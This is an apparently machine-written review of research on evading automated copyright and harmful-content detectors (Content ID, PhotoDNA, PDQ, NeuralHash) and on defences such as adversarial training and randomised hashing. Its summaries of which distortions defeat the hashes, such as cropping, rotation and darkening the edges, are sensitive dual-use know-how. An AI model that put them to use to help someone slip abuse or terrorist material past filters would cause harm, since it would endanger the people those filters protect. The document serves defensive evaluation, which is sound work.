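# Defending copyright and harmful-content detectors against evasion: adversarial training and other defences, and how well they work

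## How content detectors work and what evasion means

Online platforms receive far more uploads than people could check, so they run automatic detectors to find copyrighted works and harmful material, such as terrorist videos or images of child sexual abuse. Evasion means altering a file so that a detector misses content it should catch. Usually, a person would still recognise the content at once. Researchers try to build detectors that still catch files altered in this way.

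Detectors come in two kinds. The first, content matching, decides whether an uploaded file is a copy, possibly altered, of an item in a reference database. The best-known example is Content ID. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, copyright owners submit audio and video files, and the system scans each new upload against them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, runs advertisements on it or tracks its viewing figures, depending on what the owner has chosen. YouTube also lets owners set how much of a video must match before the system claims it, and whether the match has to be in the sound, the picture or both.

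A content classifier assesses whether new material belongs to a forbidden category, without needing a reference copy. A filter for sexual images, for example, uses a model trained on many labelled pictures to score each new picture, and the service hides or blocks those that score above a chosen limit. Platforms need both kinds of detector because a matcher can only find material that is already in its database. A matcher also doesn't identify what a picture shows. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may, although a good classifier would label all four "hamburger".

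### From file to verdict

A matcher computes a fingerprint of the upload, searches the database for similar fingerprints, and declares a match if the similarity reaches a set level, called the match threshold. A fingerprint is a compact description of audio, image or video, computed so that altered copies give similar descriptions. Image fingerprints are usually called perceptual hashes. The ordinary file hashes used to check downloads would not work here, because changing one pixel gives a completely different value.

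For music, the classic method comes from Shazam, a service that names a song from a few seconds of sound recorded on a phone. Wang described it in 2003 in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*. The program first makes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than all their neighbours, and discards their loudness. Wang chose peaks because strong ones tend to survive background noise and compression. The program then pairs each peak with several others in a nearby zone and stores, for every pair, the two frequencies and the time between them.

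To identify a recording, the program looks up its pairs in the database. An unrelated song will share a few pairs by chance, at scattered times. The right song shares many, all with the same time shift, so each pair might occur 42 seconds later in the reference than in the upload. The score is the number of shared pairs with the same shift. Wang set the threshold by collecting the scores of wrong songs, allowing for the number of tracks in the database, and choosing an acceptable rate of false positives, such as 0.1% or 0.01%.

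This method can make a reliable match even if only 1–2% of the pairs from a badly corrupted 15-second sample survive. In a test with 10,000 tracks and noise recorded in a pub, Wang's program recognised about half of the 15-second samples when the noise had roughly eight times the power of the music.

Image hashes work on the same principle. In Ofcom's simple example, the program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the brightness within each square, then writes 1 if the square is brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 if it is darker, producing a string of 25 bits. Saving the picture in another format changes the pixel values slightly but seldom moves a square's brightness across the average, so most or all of the bits stay the same.

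PDQ is a working version of this idea. Facebook, its developer, described it in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) as one of the tools the company used to detect harmful content. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry tested it on police case files and outlined how it works in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019). PDQ shrinks the picture by averaging, then applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps a 16 × 16 block of the resulting numbers and changes each of these 256 numbers to 1 if it is above their median and 0 otherwise.

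### A worked example

To compare two hashes of this kind, a detector counts the positions where they differ. For instance, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two places. PDQ's developers recommend treating two pictures as a match if at most 30 of the 256 bits differ. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits, because each bit is as likely to differ as to agree.

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, altered 250,000 photographs in several everyday ways and measured how far each copy's hash was from the original's. Their average distances for PDQ, converted from shares of the hash into bits, are as follows.

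| Compared with the original | Average differing bits (of 256) | At a threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved at 30% JPEG quality | about 2 | match |
| Copy enlarged to 150% | about 6 | match |
| Copy with a small watermark | about 26 | match, but near the limit |
| Copy with 5% cut from every side | about 83 | no match |
| Unrelated photograph | 128 | no match |

The heavily compressed copy is well within the distance limit, so it still matches the original. The cropped copy keeps 81% of the picture area and is easy to recognise, but its distance from the original is nearly three times the limit, so the matcher treats it as a different picture. This happens because PDQ describes the frame as a whole, and cropping shifts everything relative to the frame.

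The police data fit this pattern. Dalins and colleagues found that the matcher still caught 99.96% of copies converted to a new file format, but missed just over half of those with a large opaque logo in the corner.

### Why not simply loosen the threshold?

Raising the limit from 30 differing bits to 83 would catch about half of the cropped copies, but it would also flag pictures that have nothing to do with the database. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) tested PDQ with almost exactly this limit, and PDQ flagged 1% of harmless images.

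How bad that is depends on how many uploads are harmless. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 100 are copies of items in its database. The strict limit catches 60 of the copies and wrongly flags one innocent upload in 100,000 (these figures are invented). Moderators then see 60 real copies and 10 false matches. If the platform loosens the limit to 83 bits, the matcher might, generously, catch all 100 copies, but at a 1% error rate it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent uploads. Only about one flag in a hundred is then correct, and each of the 40 additional copies comes with about 250 additional false matches.

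Two standard measures describe this exchange. In the definitions of Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), recall is the share of target content that the technology detects, and precision is the share of detected content that really is target content. Loosening the threshold in the example lifts recall from 60% to 100% and drops precision from 86% to 1%. In general, if p is the share of uploads that are copies, r the recall and f the share of innocent uploads that the matcher flags, then

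precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is even smaller. If one upload in 100 were a copy, about half of the uploads flagged by the same loose matcher would be copies. The same arithmetic applies to content classifiers, and it explains why the British draft tells search services to consider the prevalence of illegal material when they configure their matching. Human reviewers can catch some of the errors, and Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* calls for more review where a service sets its matcher to favour recall. But reviewers cost money, and in the earlier example they would review 99 innocent uploads for every real copy.

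As a database grows, each upload has more chances to match something by accident, so even a negligible error rate per comparison can become a serious one per upload. In McKeown and Buchanan's data, the distance between unrelated pictures has a standard deviation of about 8 bits, so a limit of 83 is about five and a half standard deviations below the average. If the distances followed a bell curve, roughly one comparison in 40 million would fall that low, and a database of a million references would falsely match about 2.5% of innocent uploads. Distances between real pictures don't follow a bell curve exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

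Copyright filters have to be more conservative than song-recognition apps about declaring a match, which leaves room for evasion. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* that an app can assume its user is playing some known song, so it may as well guess, whereas a wrong guess by a copyright filter can block an innocent person's upload.

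### Ordinary and adversarial changes

The alterations described so far (compression, cropping, noise and tempo changes) are all ordinary distortions, which means nobody has optimised them against the detector. Intent does not matter for this definition. A film crop meant to escape Content ID is still an ordinary distortion, because it does not depend on how the detector works. An adversarial perturbation is computed to change the detector's output while the file still looks or sounds much the same.

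Researchers usually state the size of a perturbation in one of two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, such as the brightness of one pixel. The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. In a grey picture of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, changing every pixel by 2 levels gives an l-infinity norm of 2 and an l2 norm of 200. Changing a single pixel by 200 levels gives 200 for both. Neither norm is a good measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels can produce a very large norm even though the picture looks the same, so a defence that works against perturbations up to a certain norm may still fail against a modest crop.

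A fingerprint that survives heavy noise may still fail under a faint adversarial perturbation. A simplified example with a single bit of a hash shows why. The bit depends on a sum in which each of 10,000 pixel values is either added or subtracted, and it flips when the sum crosses a limit. If random noise moves every pixel one level up or down, the changes mostly cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by about 100, the square root of 10,000. If every change instead pushes the sum in the same direction, it shifts by 10,000. This is a hundred times the effect, although both changes have an l-infinity norm of 1 and an l2 norm of 100.

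The gap is often much smaller for real detectors, which are not simple sums with equal weights. When Saadatpanah and colleagues attacked two commercial music detectors without knowing their internals, they needed random noise three to four times as large as their chosen perturbation. But tests with ordinary distortions still measure the effect of typical directions, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

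In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the same image hashes against ordinary distortions and deliberate attacks. Before they added any defence of their own, seven hashes missed between 0% and 0.8% of copies altered by compression, cropping, rotation and similar changes. When the attacker knew how the hash worked, between 94% and 100% of evasion attempts succeeded. (An eighth hash matched every pair of unrelated images, so its scores mean little.) A nearly perfect score on ordinary distortions therefore predicts very little about attacks. The attack figures average over three perturbation sizes, and the larger ones degrade the picture considerably, so they do not show that an invisible change defeats every hash.

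An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send it files and see the results, or must prepare the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real detector. On the same seven hashes, the success rate of black-box attacks ranged from 0% to 73%. White-box access is plausible for image matching, because PDQ is public and McKeown and Buchanan tested NeuralHash, Apple's image hash, on a model extracted from iPhone software. Content ID's internals, however, remain secret.

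An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. A defence can defeat every older attack simply because none was designed to evade it. If the attacker cannot adjust to the defence, a high score may only show that the attack was out of date.

A collision is the opposite error to evasion: two unrelated files have matching fingerprints, by accident or by design. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *CERTPHASH*, describe deliberate collisions as harder to achieve than evasion, and the PDQ numbers suggest why. If the matching limit is 30 differing bits, an attacker can evade it by changing any 31 bits of an exact copy's fingerprint. To make a typical unrelated picture collide with a chosen reference, the attacker has to make about 98 particular bits agree. Defenders still have to limit collisions, because a matcher that declares everything a match can never be evaded but is useless.

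### Defences and the evidence for them

Defenders can train the detector on distorted copies (data augmentation), on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training), or towards a provable limit on the effect of perturbations (certified training). They can also randomise the matching, harden the reference copies before publication, or watch for users who probe the system repeatedly.

The evidence for these defences comes from four types of source, each suited to different questions. One is tests of deployed systems, in which researchers upload altered files to a real service. Such a test can prove that a particular change got through at a particular time, and it covers hidden parts of the service that no laboratory can copy. But it rarely reveals why the file got through, and the operator may change the system soon afterwards.

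Laboratory experiments are the best way to measure whether a defence itself causes an improvement, because researchers can run thousands of trials with and without it under known conditions. But a defence that stops one attack may fail against a better one, so the measured attack success rate is a lower limit on what an attacker with the same access and perturbation size could achieve. The laboratory model may also differ from the one a platform runs.

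Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change a given decision, whatever method the attacker uses. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority decision. Its guarantees hold with a stated statistical confidence. The proof covers only the model, files and norm it was derived for. For example, Sun and colleagues certify their matcher against small l2 perturbations but test cropping and rotation separately, because the certificate does not cover those changes.

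Operating records, such as counts of claims, removals and successful appeals, come from real uploads. They can show how a detector performs at full scale and how often people contest its decisions, although many wrongly flagged users may never appeal. They are least useful for measuring evasion, because a copy the detector misses appears in them only if a rights holder, a user or a later scan finds it.

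## Tests of detectors in use

Outsiders have publicly tested only a few of the detectors in use. In the best-known test, Saadatpanah and colleagues attacked YouTube's Content ID and AudioTag, a free website that names songs from short clips. They prepared their perturbations on a stand-in model, a small neural network that imitates Shazam's peak-based fingerprint, and then submitted the altered music to the real services.

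The version released in 2019 covers 30-second fragments of two songs, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". Both services recognised the original fragments but not the altered ones. The table gives the largest change to any single value of the sound wave, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Service | Perturbation that evaded it | Random noise that evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.12 |
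| Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 |

AudioTag's operators advertise that it recognises songs even in poor recordings, but it failed to recognise songs altered in ways that listeners would not easily notice. The changes that got songs past Content ID were quite noticeable, though anyone would still have recognised the song at once.

A test on two songs can show that such a perturbation can get through, but it gives almost no idea how often. An attack that worked on only 22% of songs would still succeed on both about one time in twenty. For the version published in 2020, Saadatpanah and colleagues used top Billboard songs from the previous ten years. Perturbations of the same sizes fooled AudioTag on 90% of the songs and Content ID on 67%, so Content ID still caught about a third of them, even though people could plainly hear the perturbation. The researchers do not report how many songs they tested,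 so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

A more skilled attacker could probably manage with smaller changes, since the researchers say that none of them was an audio expert and that their stand-in model was rudimentary. Their project page, University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems*, adds that commercial detectors probably use neural networks and so differ considerably from the stand-in, which would explain why evading the real services took larger perturbations. In a white-box attack on the stand-in itself, a change of 0.038 removed 99% of the fingerprint, and the researchers report that listeners could not notice such changes. Removing that much of the fingerprint does not guarantee a failed match, because Wang's matcher could still recognise some samples with 1–2% of their peak pairs left.

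The researchers called on platforms to harden their systems and named adversarial training as an existing defence. They did not test it or any other defence, so their results provide a baseline for measuring improvement but no evidence that a particular remedy works.

### Are copyright filters especially exposed?

Saadatpanah and colleagues also gave three reasons why copyright detection should be easier to attack than most uses of machine learning, though some hold up better than others.

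People send files directly to upload services, with no microphone or camera in between to spoil a delicate perturbation. An altered stop sign, by contrast, has to fool a car's camera from many angles and in changing light. The perturbations in these tests survived being uploaded to YouTube, but the tests didn't compare direct uploads with re-recorded ones, so the results don't show how much harder a microphone would have made the attack.

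They also point to the cautious match threshold that a copyright filter needs because nearly all uploads don't infringe copyright. But Content ID was harder to evade than the song-recognition website AudioTag, the opposite of what we would expect if the threshold were the main weakness. Content ID took perturbations more than three times as large, and even those failed on a third of the songs. The two services differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't refute the argument, but a cautious threshold evidently need not make a detector weak.

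Their remaining reason is that different works can be very similar. They compare this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with many similar categories, such as breeds of dog, where a small change to a picture often puts it in the wrong category. The analogy seems loose for content matching, because an evader only has to bring the similarity below the match threshold, and the altered song need not resemble any other song. Similar works do matter indirectly, because they stop the operator from loosening the threshold. The music tests did not measure that effect, though later work on photographs of faces did.

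### What listeners hear

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, asked 35 student volunteers to compare 60 pairs of original and altered clips and rate the difference from 0 (imperceptible) to 5 (very noisy). They then checked whether the usual norms ranked the clips as the listeners did. Agreement was 0.09 for the l-infinity norm and 0.39 for the l2 norm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

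The researchers used the ratings to build a model that predicts how different an altered clip will sound, and used its predictions to make perturbations that would bother listeners less. For the YouTube test, they took clips from 32 hit songs in eight genres and, with only black-box access to Content ID, altered each clip just enough to get past it. Fourteen of the original volunteers and a second group of 15 newcomers then rated the altered clips.

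Listeners found the changes least noticeable in classical music, with average ratings of 0.7 from the original volunteers and 1.6 from the newcomers. When Duan and colleagues repeated the 2020 attack on classical clips, the same groups rated it 3.2 and 2.9. Rock was harder to alter discreetly, with ratings of 2.0 and 2.6, which on their scale means a noticeable difference with slight noise. Because people usually have no original to compare with, the researchers also played some clips alone. Among listeners who did not know the song, 81% of the first group and 70% of the second did not clearly notice anything wrong.

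Comparing the methods at equal success rates gives the same result. When 80% of the newer attack's clips evaded Content ID, their predicted rating was about 2.5, compared with nearly 4 for the 2020 attack and nearly 5 for random noise. The model that predicted these ratings was typically off by around 0.7 of a point on new clips, so prediction error alone can't explain the advantage over the 2020 attack. However, all the listeners were students between 20 and 35 with no musical expertise, and trained listeners might be less forgiving.

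The loud noise in the 2020 test came from that particular attack, and evading Content ID did not require it. This complicates adversarial training, the remedy that Saadatpanah and colleagues had proposed. Such training normally uses perturbations whose norm is below a set limit, but a change can be large by that measure and still sound harmless. Duan and colleagues suggest training against changes that sound small instead, but their measure of perceived difference does not suit the optimisation that adversarial training requires, and they left finding a workable substitute to later research.

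Google's staff first classed the problem as an abuse risk when it was reported to them. Google pointed out that YouTube takes down copyrighted content when the owner asks, and eventually decided not to track the problem as a security bug.

This appears to be the most recent published retest of Content ID. *MAIA* (2025), a paper on attacks against music-analysis systems, still cites the 2020 experiment for its claim that small perturbations can evade Content ID, and calls the music domain "comparatively underexplored".

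### Image hashes and a limited attacker

Researchers can study image hashes more closely, because they can run copies of the programs on their own computers. The most important in practice is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009 and which many platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has not published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024) pieced together its likely steps in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. The program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 × 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it computes four numbers between 0 and 255 that describe how the brightness rises and falls across and down the square. The hash is the resulting list of 144 numbers. Two pictures match if their lists are close enough, though Steinebach knew of no official threshold.

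Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash on 100 photographs. Their black-box attacker could submit a picture and read its hash. They allowed at most 5,000 such queries per picture and rejected any result that distorted the picture beyond a fixed limit, roughly a tenth of the brightness range for a typical pixel. They concluded that all three hashes were notably robust, which contradicts most of the earlier literature.

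Their results only partly support this. The table shows how often the best of their six attacks succeeded, depending on how much of the hash had to change to count as evasion.

| Share of hash bits changed | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| more than 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| more than 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |

Madden and colleagues rely on the bottom row. They chose 30% because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by at least that much. But an evader only has to miss the match threshold, and at PDQ's recommended limit, changing 31 bits, or 12%, is enough. By that standard, the success rate against PDQ would be between 10% and 64%, well above the 1% in the bottom row.

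The correction is harder to make for PhotoDNA because Madden and colleagues counted differing bits, whereas most users measure how much the 144 numbers in each hash differ. Going from 127 to 128 changes all eight bits of a number but raises its value by only one. An ordinary PhotoDNA comparison might therefore still match some of the pictures in the 92%.

The query limit explains much of the dispute with earlier work. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye concluded in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022) that hash-based scanning on users' devices was not robust. According to Madden and colleagues, that team evaded PDQ at the strict 30% level in 73% of cases, with similar distortion but up to eight million queries per picture. Whether 5,000 or eight million queries is realistic depends on where the hash runs. Someone who has to upload every attempt to a platform could hardly make millions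 of attempts unnoticed, and would normally learn only whether the file got through, which reveals far less than the hash itself. Someone with a copy of the program can query it for as long as they like. Madden and colleagues had such copies, and say the programs' slowness limited how many queries and pictures they could process. Their attacker therefore has the access of someone with a private copy but a query limit closer to an uploader's.

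They also tried to make a picture's hash match a chosen target, but every attempt failed when the hashes had to agree to within 10%. This is good evidence that deliberate collisions are difficult on a small budget. They also argue that an evader needs the ability to match a chosen hash, to avoid accidentally matching another forbidden one. That seems doubtful, because a hash that no longer matches the original would rarely come close to another entry in the database.

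An evader may not need the optimised attack. In an appendix, Madden and colleagues applied ordinary distortions to 1,000 pictures, without the limit on distortion. Compression and resizing never changed more than 30% of any hash. Rotation by a random angle changed more than 30% of the hash for every picture with PhotoDNA and PDQ, and for 96% with NeuralHash. Darkening the edges of the picture did so for 94% of pictures with PhotoDNA, 57% with NeuralHash and 44% with PDQ. The researchers suggest that data augmentation would help, which makes sense for NeuralHash, a trained network, but PhotoDNA and PDQ have no trained part to improve.

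### Flipping hash bits at random

Madden and colleagues proposed a defence in which the service randomly flips a fixed share of the bits in each hash. A black-box attacker learns from small differences between the hashes of slightly different pictures, and the random flips hide those differences. The researchers estimated that the hashes' natural jitter is already about 10,000 times as powerful as the signal the attacker is looking for, so the defence strengthens an existing effect.

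The three strongest attacks were repeated with 10% of the bits flipped. When an attack had to change 30% of the hash to succeed, the best success rate fell from 92% to 27% against PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% against NeuralHash. Against PDQ, it fell to zero at every threshold tested. PhotoDNA did not improve at the lower thresholds, where the best attack still succeeded every time when it had to change 10% of the hash and 99% of the time when it had to change 20%. Flipping 20% or 30% of the bits instead of 10% made almost no difference, which is odd if the added noise is what stops the attack.

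They do not report how the flips affect ordinary matching, and for PDQ the damage could be severe. Flipping 10% of the 256 bits changes about 26 of them, which is nearly the limit of 30 differing bits for a match, even if the picture is unaltered. Based on McKeown and Buchanan's averages, a heavily compressed copy would then differ by about 28 bits and still match. An enlarged copy would differ by about 31 and a copy with a small watermark by about 47, so both would be missed. If the service flipped 20% of the bits, even an identical copy would fail to match. The operator could raise the limit to compensate, but this would produce more false matches.

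The tests also leave out adaptive attacks. The defence only works while the attacker has to query the service's noisy version of the hash program. Someone with a clean copy could use it to prepare the picture, and the flips applied after upload would, if anything, push the picture's hash further from the original's. The defence therefore suits a hash that stays on a company's servers better than one shipped on every phone.

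### Accidental matches between faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), judged NeuralHash and PhotoDNA much more harshly. They computed the hashes of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and, without altering any to force a match, looked for different pictures that matched by accident and near-identical pictures that did not match.

NeuralHash produces 96 bits. If these behaved like independent coin tosses, the first two unrelated pictures with the same hash should turn up after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures. In a set of face pictures, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the first such collision after about 70,000 pictures, and 12 in the whole set. Heavily blurring the pictures raised the number of collisions to 270. A comparison set of photographs without people produced none. Because faces are alike, some bits nearly always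 have the same value on these pictures and others tend to change together, so the hash holds much less information than 96 independent bits would.

Excluding at least 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates, the set contains about 198,000 pictures, which form 19.6 billion pairs. Twelve collisions is a rate of one in 1.6 billion pairs, which is what a perfectly random hash of about 31 bits would produce.

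PhotoDNA's results depend on the threshold. The distance here is the l2 norm of the difference between the two lists of 144 numbers.

| PhotoDNA threshold | False matches among faces | Near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

The miss counts may be too high, because the researchers treated pictures with very similar poses as near-identical, and some of these may be separate photographs that a matcher isn't meant to match. NeuralHash missed 65% on the same basis, but the researchers counted only exact matches, whereas Apple's published design also accepts close ones.

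Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compare their false matches with an often-repeated estimate, from one of PhotoDNA's creators, of at most one error in 50 billion. If that means one error per 50 billion uploads, their results contradict it by a wide margin. If it means one per 50 billion comparisons, a false match in 19.6 billion pairs would happen about one time in three. At a threshold of 175, though, the rate is one in about 610 million comparisons, roughly 80 times the claimed rate. At that rate, about one innocent face in 600 would match an entry in a database of a million faces.

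Tests of PhotoDNA support the third argument of Saadatpanah and colleagues, that similar works make detection harder. Steinebach measured how high PhotoDNA's threshold must be to recognise cropped pictures. For pictures 400 pixels long, it had to be between 125 and 150 when one line of pixels was cropped from the top and left edges, and between 225 and 250 when nine lines were. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found their first false match at a distance of 144, and stopped their analysis at 225 because false matches multiplied so quickly beyond it. An operator who sets the threshold high enough to withstand even a slight crop will therefore soon get accidental matches between faces.

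These results are compatible with Madden and colleagues' measurements, although the two papers' conclusions sound opposed. Madden and colleagues' attacker had 5,000 attempts to alter one particular picture so that it produced one particular hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accepted a match between any two of 198,000 pictures, a far easier goal with billions of pairs that could match. They also used faces, while Madden and colleagues used a varied collection of photographs. A hash can resist deliberate collisions when the attacker has few attempts and still produce accidental ones across a large collection. Neither paper covers evasion by an attacker who knows the algorithm. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) examine that case for PhotoDNA in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*.

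It is unclear how well the collision rates apply to real abuse material, because the celebrity photographs are mostly frontal portraits and more than 70% of them show white people. A single false match by NeuralHash would not have exposed anyone under Apple's plan, since Apple's engineers have spoken of requiring around 30 matches before the system flagged an account. Apple withdrew the plan after protests over privacy, but NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

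### What outsiders cannot see

Content ID was much harder to evade than AudioTag in the 2020 tests, but the tests don't show which defence, if any, made the difference. Other platforms therefore can't tell from them what to copy. YouTube may have trained Content ID on distorted or adversarial examples, or Content ID may use a different kind of fingerprint that the stand-in model happened to match poorly.

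The tests also do not show whether YouTube has improved Content ID since. Duan and colleagues reran the 2020 attack, but they used different songs and reported predicted listener ratings, whereas Saadatpanah and colleagues had reported norms. The success rates therefore cannot be compared on a common scale.

A file that gets through on the day of upload may still be taken down later. In an early test described by EFF, the American digital-rights group, a YouTube user uploaded 82 videos with altered versions of one pop song. Content ID generally found matches within minutes, but it also appeared to be checking videos uploaded before it was introduced. Neither of the later music studies reports tracking its uploads over time.

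Image hashes are easier to check. When Apple appeared to have replaced NeuralHash on its computers in early 2024, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found very similar rates of false matches in the new version. Apple reproduced all of their original results, and the two researchers confirm that their PhotoDNA figures hold for the version now in use. But a platform may run several hashes, add a classifier and send doubtful cases to reviewers, and a picture that evades PhotoDNA on a researcher's computer could still be caught by that combination. Researchers cannot lawfully test this by uploading images of child abuse. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to such material to help test the hashes on it, but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper.

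## Laboratory experiments on adversarial training for image and video matching

Saadatpanah and colleagues recommended adversarial training to copyright platforms without testing it. Other researchers have since tested it on image matching, where they can train a matcher with and without the defence and attack both with white-box access. The defence needs a detector with trainable parts, which PDQ and PhotoDNA lack, so an operator would have to replace them with a neural network and compute a new fingerprint for every item in the database. A platform that received its reference hashes from another organisation, without the pictures, could not compute the new fingerprints alone.

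### The training loop

A neural network computes its output using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In ordinary training, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the errors with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. The program looks for the small change to each example that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the weights using the changed examples. If θ stands for the weights, x for a training example, δ for the perturbation, ε for its largest permitted size and L for the loss, the aim is

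min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ],

where E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the most damage an attacker could do to the current network. The outer minimum is the choice of weights that keeps this damage as small as possible.

A program can't try every perturbation, so the inner search follows the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The program moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value more than ε from the original, and repeats. For a hash bit that depends on a simple sum of pixel values, as in the earlier example, one step of size ε would find the worst perturbation, because the harmful direction for each pixel never changes. In a neural network, that direction depends on all the other pixels, so the search takes several steps and may still miss the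 worst case. Adversarial training therefore gives no proof of robustness, and Yang and colleagues use an adversarially trained hash only as a baseline for their certified one.

Once the search ends, the program keeps the perturbed examples fixed and adjusts the weights. This changes the network's weak points, so the program has to search again for the next batch. Each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a three-step search should roughly quadruple the computing needed for training.

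Image experiments usually give ε, the limit on how far each colour value may change, as a fraction of the brightness range. An ε of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which people seldom notice in a photograph.

### From categories to fingerprints

A content classifier's loss measures how far the predicted category is from the correct label. A matcher has no fixed categories, because it has to tell every item in the database apart from all the others, and new items keep arriving. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a contrastive loss, which is small when copies of the same picture have similar fingerprints and different pictures have different ones.

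At each training step, the program takes a batch of pictures and makes two altered versions of each. Here a fingerprint is a list of numbers, and the program compares fingerprints by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If s(i, k) is the similarity between pictures i and k, and j is the other version of picture i, the loss for picture i is

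−log( e^(s(i, j)/τ) / sum over all k ≠ i of e^(s(i, k)/τ) ).

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1 in most of their experiments.

In an invented example, a picture has a similarity of 0.9 with its copy, and of 0.2 and 0.1 with two unrelated pictures. The copy contributes e⁹, or about 8,100, to the sum, and the unrelated pictures together contribute about 10, so the loss is almost zero. If a perturbation lowers the similarity with the copy to 0.3 and raises the 0.2 to 0.4, the copy contributes about 20 and the unrelated pictures about 57, and the loss rises to 1.35. The inner search looks for perturbations like this one, and the outer adjustment changes the weights until the perturbed picture is close to its copy again.

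The training perturbs every picture in the batch, including both versions of the same picture. An uploader can normally change only the upload, not the reference, so the training is harsher than a real attack in this respect.

Training must push the hashes of unrelated pictures apart. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, first tried a loss that only required an attacked picture to have the same hash as its clean version. The network learned to give every picture the same hash, which satisfies that loss perfectly but makes the matcher useless.

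Singhi and colleagues believed they were the first to train perceptual hashes adversarially, but *ARIA* came three years earlier, and there is older work on a related task. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) credits an earlier algorithm, ATRDH, as the first effective adversarial training for hashing networks, and *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) sets out the same kind of min-max objective. Those networks learn from category labels, so a search with a picture of a dog succeeds if it returns other dogs, whereas a copy matcher has to find one particular photograph.

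### One million pictures and two million distractors

Li and colleagues worked on a provenance system that takes a picture found online, looks up the original in a trusted database and highlights any edits. They assumed a white-box attacker because C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media files come from, proposes computing fingerprints on users' own devices, where anyone can study the program.

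The researchers trained a standard image network on one million images from Behance, a website where artists show their work. The inner search for adversarial perturbations took three steps, and training also used data augmentation with compression, rotation, cropping and similar distortions. They tested the network on PSBattles, a collection of photographs with digitally edited versions, and added two million stock photographs to the database as distractors. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The researchers saved the attacked images as JPEG files before testing, so compression could have disrupted the perturbations.

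The table gives recall, which here means the percentage of searches in which the correct original was ranked first. In each cell, the first figure is without an attack and the second is under attack.

| Model | Ordinary distortions | Edited pictures | Edited and distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model by Black and colleagues | 74.1 / 0.0 | 80.1 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 0.0 |
| New training pictures, no adversarial training | 97.8 / 1.3 | 88.6 / 0.4 | 84.7 / 1.0 |
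| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 96.4 / 83.0 | 91.6 / 85.1 | 86.7 / 69.7 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 94.2 / 83.7 | 90.4 / 85.5 | 83.1 / 69.3 |

In its abstract, *ARIA* reports recall on edited pictures of 91.6% without an attack and 85.1% under attack, compared with 80.1% and 0.0% for the earlier model. The earlier model was also trained on a different set of pictures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Compared with the model in the second row, which is a better control, adversarial training raised recall on edited pictures by 3 points without an attack and by almost 85 points under attack. It lowered recall on pictures with ordinary distortions by 1.4 points when there was no attack. Few defences in this field have such a large measured effect with so small a loss.

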